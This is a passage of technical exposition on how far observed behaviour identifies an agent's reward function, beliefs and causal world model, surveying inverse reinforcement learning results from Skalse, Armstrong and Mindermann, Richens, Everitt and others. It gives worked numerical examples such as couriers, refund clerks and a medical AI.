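Suppose a courier can get home in two steps by either a left or a right road, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The shaped rewards below use a potential Φ of −10 halfway along the left road, 20 halfway along the right road, and 0 at the start and at home.

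| Road and reward | First step | Second step | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, original | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Right, original | 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Left, shaped | −9 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Right, shaped | 20 | −15 | 6.5 | 12.5 |

With γ at 0.9, each road has the same total under both reward functions, and the courier goes left. But an observer who had inferred the shaped rewards would wrongly expect a less patient courier, with γ at 0.5, to go right.

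### How much each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains ambiguous about the reward function when a learner has unlimited data of various kinds from one environment.

| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
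| Action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while its average stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | The scale and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which ones are zero |

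If people's errors follow the assumed Boltzmann model, noisy comparisons contain more information than error-free ones, because how often people choose the better clip shows how much better it is. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order, which isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance, as the earlier gamble between A and nothing showed. Most of the other kinds of data determine an optimal policy for the environment they came from, so their ambiguity does no harm there.

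A reward function that fits an agent's decisions on one distribution can do great harm on another. Suppose a driver brakes on an icy road, and the car stops half the time and skids half the time. If stopping earns 4 and skidding earns 2, braking is worth 3 on average. It is also worth 3 if stopping earns 100 and skidding earns −94, so we can't tell the two reward functions apart from the driver's choices on this road. New tyres then raise the chance of stopping to 90%. Braking is now worth 3.8 under the first reward function and 80.6 under the second. If the first is correct and a detour is worth 10, a planner using the second would brake when it should take the detour. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, a reward function that fits a policy perfectly in the old environment can give the actions any average rewards in the new one.

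This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state as well as with the current state and action. It also covers every reward function that fits the data, however contrived. The disabled "ant" crawled forwards on a learned reward because Fu and colleagues had ruled out many such functions in advance. In this example, comparisons of single-step clips would have shown what stopping and skidding are worth, but not the reward for anything that was impossible on the old tyres.

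### The same behaviour with opposite goals

These results assume that the expert either acts optimally or errs at random in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

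Suppose a clerk at the refunds desk pays nearly everyone, including obvious liars. The clerk may want to protect the shop's money but be gullible, or may want only to please customers and be doing it perfectly. The clerk may even want the shop to lose money, but plan as if trying to protect it and pay the liars out of gullibility. In fact, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward function and produces that policy.

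Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). Any pair that fits the behaviour yields the policy once we apply p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything
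- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative

Each of these pairs needs only a few lines of code in addition to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair needs much more because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the reward function and the planner of any realistic pair gives a pair that is about as simple but has the opposite goal. Both predict the same behaviour in every environment, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help distinguish the two pairs.

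Whatever policy an AI follows to serve such a person, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, for example, the worst regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other rule guarantees a lower limit.

The argument about simplicity is less secure than the rest. It depends on the programming language, and the claim that realistic pairs are complicated is a conjecture. The evidence is mostly that people disagree about what counts as irrational, between cultures and even with their own earlier judgements. The problem also arises only when the AI has to do better than the clerk, which is the task Christiano thought would be very hard for ambitious value learning. An AI that only has to copy the clerk avoids it, because all the pairs give the same policy.

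The replies all add assumptions about the planner. Boltzmann rationality excludes the reversed clerk because it assumes that serious errors are rarer than minor ones. But under this assumption, a mistake that people keep repeating is wrongly counted as evidence that they like the result. Evans and colleagues model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and infer them together with the preferences. This helps only with biases that somebody has thought to include. A more flexible method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour, assuming the true planner is similar to the starting one. One could also treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

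Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, because no amount of behaviour can establish them. People must make some of these assumptions too, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weak ones, with enough data, would settle the rest.

### Predicting an agent whose utility is known

Knowing an agent's utility function exactly isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on its beliefs about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an agent's past behaviour narrows down what it might do in a new environment.

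They assume that the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility according to a causal world model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it is right about the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. The observer knows these effects too, and can measure the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. An *intervention* then sets some variable to a fixed value z, whatever its value would otherwise have been.

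Let c be what the agent observes before it decides. For a decision d, let p be the probability in training of c together with the value z, m the average utility in those cases, and w the probability that the variable had some other value. After the intervention, the agent's expected utility for d must lie between

L(d) = mp / (p + w)

and

U(d) = (mp + w) / (p + w)

Past data show what happens when the variable has the value z naturally. We get L by assuming the worst about all other cases, and U by assuming the best. We can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d has L(d) > U(d*). If none does, then d* is best under at least one world model that fits everything the agent has done, and not best under at least one other that also fits.

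Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which the AI can't tell apart. Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is good and 0 otherwise.

| Patient type | Z | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
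| 5 | 0 | No | No |

In training, B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the AI prescribes B. Now suppose all the patients also take a drug that sets Z to 1. The AI observes nothing beforehand, so both denominators equal 1. Types 1 and 4, each 20% of patients, already had good blood pressure. B cures both types and A cures one, so B must cure at least 40% of all patients and A at least 20%. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond with good blood pressure, so B could cure anywhere from 40% to 100% and A from 20% to 80%, and these ranges overlap. Two world models that fit the data can therefore disagree about which treatment is better. If B cures 80% and A cures 20%, the AI should still prescribe B, but an AI whose model has B curing 40% and A curing 80% would switch to A.

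If good blood pressure had been more common in training, we could have predicted the choice. Suppose a share p of patients have good blood pressure naturally, and that B cures all of them and A cures half, as in the table. After the intervention, B cures at least p of all patients and A cures at most 1 − p/2, so the AI is certain to choose B if p is above two thirds.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The next table gives the lowest possible values of the AI's estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other. A value above zero would make the choice certain, and −1 means the data don't help.

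| Assumptions | B's advantage over A | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs about training are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| In the new population 90% have Z = 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI knows only that something about Z has changed | −1 | −1 |

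Experience of several environments narrows the ranges, and so does knowledge of causes. For example, a pharmacologist could probably rule out many of the world models that the bounds allow.

### What broad competence requires

The medical AI was unpredictable because it needed to know very little about causes to make good decisions in one environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that decides well after enough different interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

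For example, suppose an inspector earns a point for each machine they correctly call "faulty" or "sound". Without looking at the machines, the inspector always says "faulty", because most of them are. Now suppose we announce that we will first repair each machine with probability q. As q increases, the inspector eventually switches to "sound". If the switch happens at q = 0.375, the chance of a fault at that repair rate must be one half, so without repairs it is 0.5/0.625 = 80%. We can then announce that we will also turn on every machine's warning light by hand, and look for the switch again. If the inspector still switches at 0.375, the light doesn't cause faults. By combining many such tests, Richens and Everitt recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's utility.

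The theorem assumes an agent that acts well under every mixture of a large class of interventions and knows which one has occurred. It covers tasks with one decision, which doesn't affect the environment but whose best choice sometimes depends on what the environment is like. It holds for all but a negligible set of finely balanced environments. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and the weakest causal links may be missing.

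In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) cite their own extension of the theorem to decisions that affect the environment. They also show how an agent can plan without knowing which shift has occurred. For instance, a delivery rover that moves to a city with slippery roads can update its beliefs about what has changed while keeping the same reward function.

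*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states and fixed dynamics, and the agent can see every state and get from any one to any other.

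We can then learn the dynamics by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a robot can try a door that opens with an unknown probability, and we let it choose between "open it at most k times in 100 tries" and "open it more than k times". A competent robot chooses the likelier goal, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the door opens. In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the estimate from the agent's choices is off by at most

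√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the limit on the error is about 0.07. The limit is higher for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but it falls to 0.02 if the agent can do so for goals of 10,001 steps. The limit can be too loose to be useful for rare events, since for P = 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.005, five times the probability. In experiments, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even for agents that strongly violated the competence assumption. But an agent that is optimal only at goals for the very next step may reveal nothing about the dynamics.

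Both theorems concern how the world works, and neither shows that a competent agent must learn what is valuable. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is fixed and already known to whoever recovers the causal model. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goal each time. They describe inferring a world model from a policy and its goals as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. A good causal model supports good decisions for any utility function that depends on the variables it covers, so an agent can need one even to pursue the wrong goal well.

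### When several environments reveal the reward

To predict how people will react to a new policy, economists often need to know what those people value. For instance, past trades alone don't show how investors would respond to a tax on trading. Watching people in several environments can supply the missing information.

Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x and passes through a cell y whenever that adds no steps. It may value y a little or not at all. In a second maze, y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If the agent settles at y and the discount factor γ is 0.8, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% as much as x.

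If the observer can create any dynamics, the same idea recovers the reward of every state. The observer first finds the best state by making the agent choose between pairs of states and keeping the winners until one is left, and finds the worst state in a similar way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, which is the standard gamble of decision analysis. Each environment can test all the states at once, so about 21 environments are enough to find the rewards of 100 states to within 1% of the range. Apart from that error, the rewards are exact up to scale and a constant, provided the agent acts optimally in each environment and isn't indifferent to everything.

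Few observers have such freedom. When Amin and Singh could change only the walls of a 10-by-10 maze, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the worth of at least one cell by more than 5, on a scale where the best cell was worth 10. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 follow-up, the explicit aim of learning from several environments was to perform well on new tasks.

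Two environments can be enough if the expert chooses actions with probabilities that reflect their value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness of known strength λ. The reward functions that fit such an expert's policy π in one environment are exactly

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

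where v can be any function of the state and E is the average over the next state s′. If v is zero, the reward is just λ log π, so it favours whatever the expert usually does. In an environment with 100 states and 5 actions, the reward function consists of 500 numbers. The policy fixes 400 of them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the other 100 are free.

The ambiguity arises because choices reflect immediate and future rewards together. Suppose a patient student, with γ = 0.9, takes a course instead of a job 69% of the time. With λ = 1, the course is worth 0.8 more overall than the job. The student may simply enjoy studying by that amount, or may dislike it and expect a good salary afterwards. We can tell which is true if an impatient student with the same tastes and γ = 0.5 is indifferent between the two. Let x be the immediate advantage of the course and w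 the salary advantage one step later. Then x + 0.9w = 0.8 and x + 0.5w = 0, so w = 2 and x = −1, which means that neither student enjoys studying.

Cao and colleagues prove that two experts with the same reward function determine it up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a computable test. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states in the two environments, and then they stack the results for all the actions. With S states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2S − 1. With 100 states, the required rank is 199, which leaves one of the 200 unknown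 state values undetermined, corresponding to the constant. In practice the observer has to estimate the policies and the dynamics, and small errors can change the answer a lot if the two environments are nearly alike.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully if the environment contains an *exogenous* variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather or the price of a share. Whether a farmer loves or hates sunshine makes no difference to the farmer's decisions as long as nobody can affect the weather. An AI that acts for the farmer doesn't need to know which is true, unless it can move the farm to a different climate. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give conditions under which any reward function that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in a given new environment, even though the experts' behaviour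 doesn't identify the true reward function.

### Recovering a utility function from an agent that has none

An observer may be able to recover a utility function that the agent itself never represents or consults. Suppose a refunds clerk has a card with two thresholds on it. The clerk refunds immediately if the customer is at least 90% likely to be honest, refuses if that probability is below 6.7%, and otherwise asks for the item to be returned first. Anyone who knows that return shipping costs 2 euros, and assumes that the thresholds are optimal, can calculate that refunding a liar costs the shop 2/0.1 = 20 euros and refusing an honest customer costs it 2/0.067 ≈ 30 euros. Neither figure is on the card, and the clerk may not know them.

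When shipping rises to 5 euros, a clerk who calculates from the two costs switches to the new refund threshold of 75%, while a clerk with only the card doesn't. But a clerk whose card has a separate line for each shipping price would also switch. We can't tell this clerk from the one who calculates by testing them only on cases the card covers. Adding an option that isn't on the card, such as store credit, could reveal the difference.

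A DPO policy is like the clerk with the card, since an observer can recover its implicit rewards but the policy doesn't use them to answer a question. When Richens and colleagues say that a general agent contains a world model, they likewise mean that the information is there. Their algorithm can extract the model from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it acts. Bellot and colleagues claim that a causal model describes the AI's behaviour, but they also make no claim about what happens inside it.

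Recovering a utility function can even be trivial. Every deterministic policy is optimal for the reward function that gives 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other, so in that sense a thermostat has a utility function too. But that function can't be used to predict what the thermostat would do with a new control. A recovered utility function helps predict new decisions only if it also explains choices in environments that the observer didn't use to construct it.
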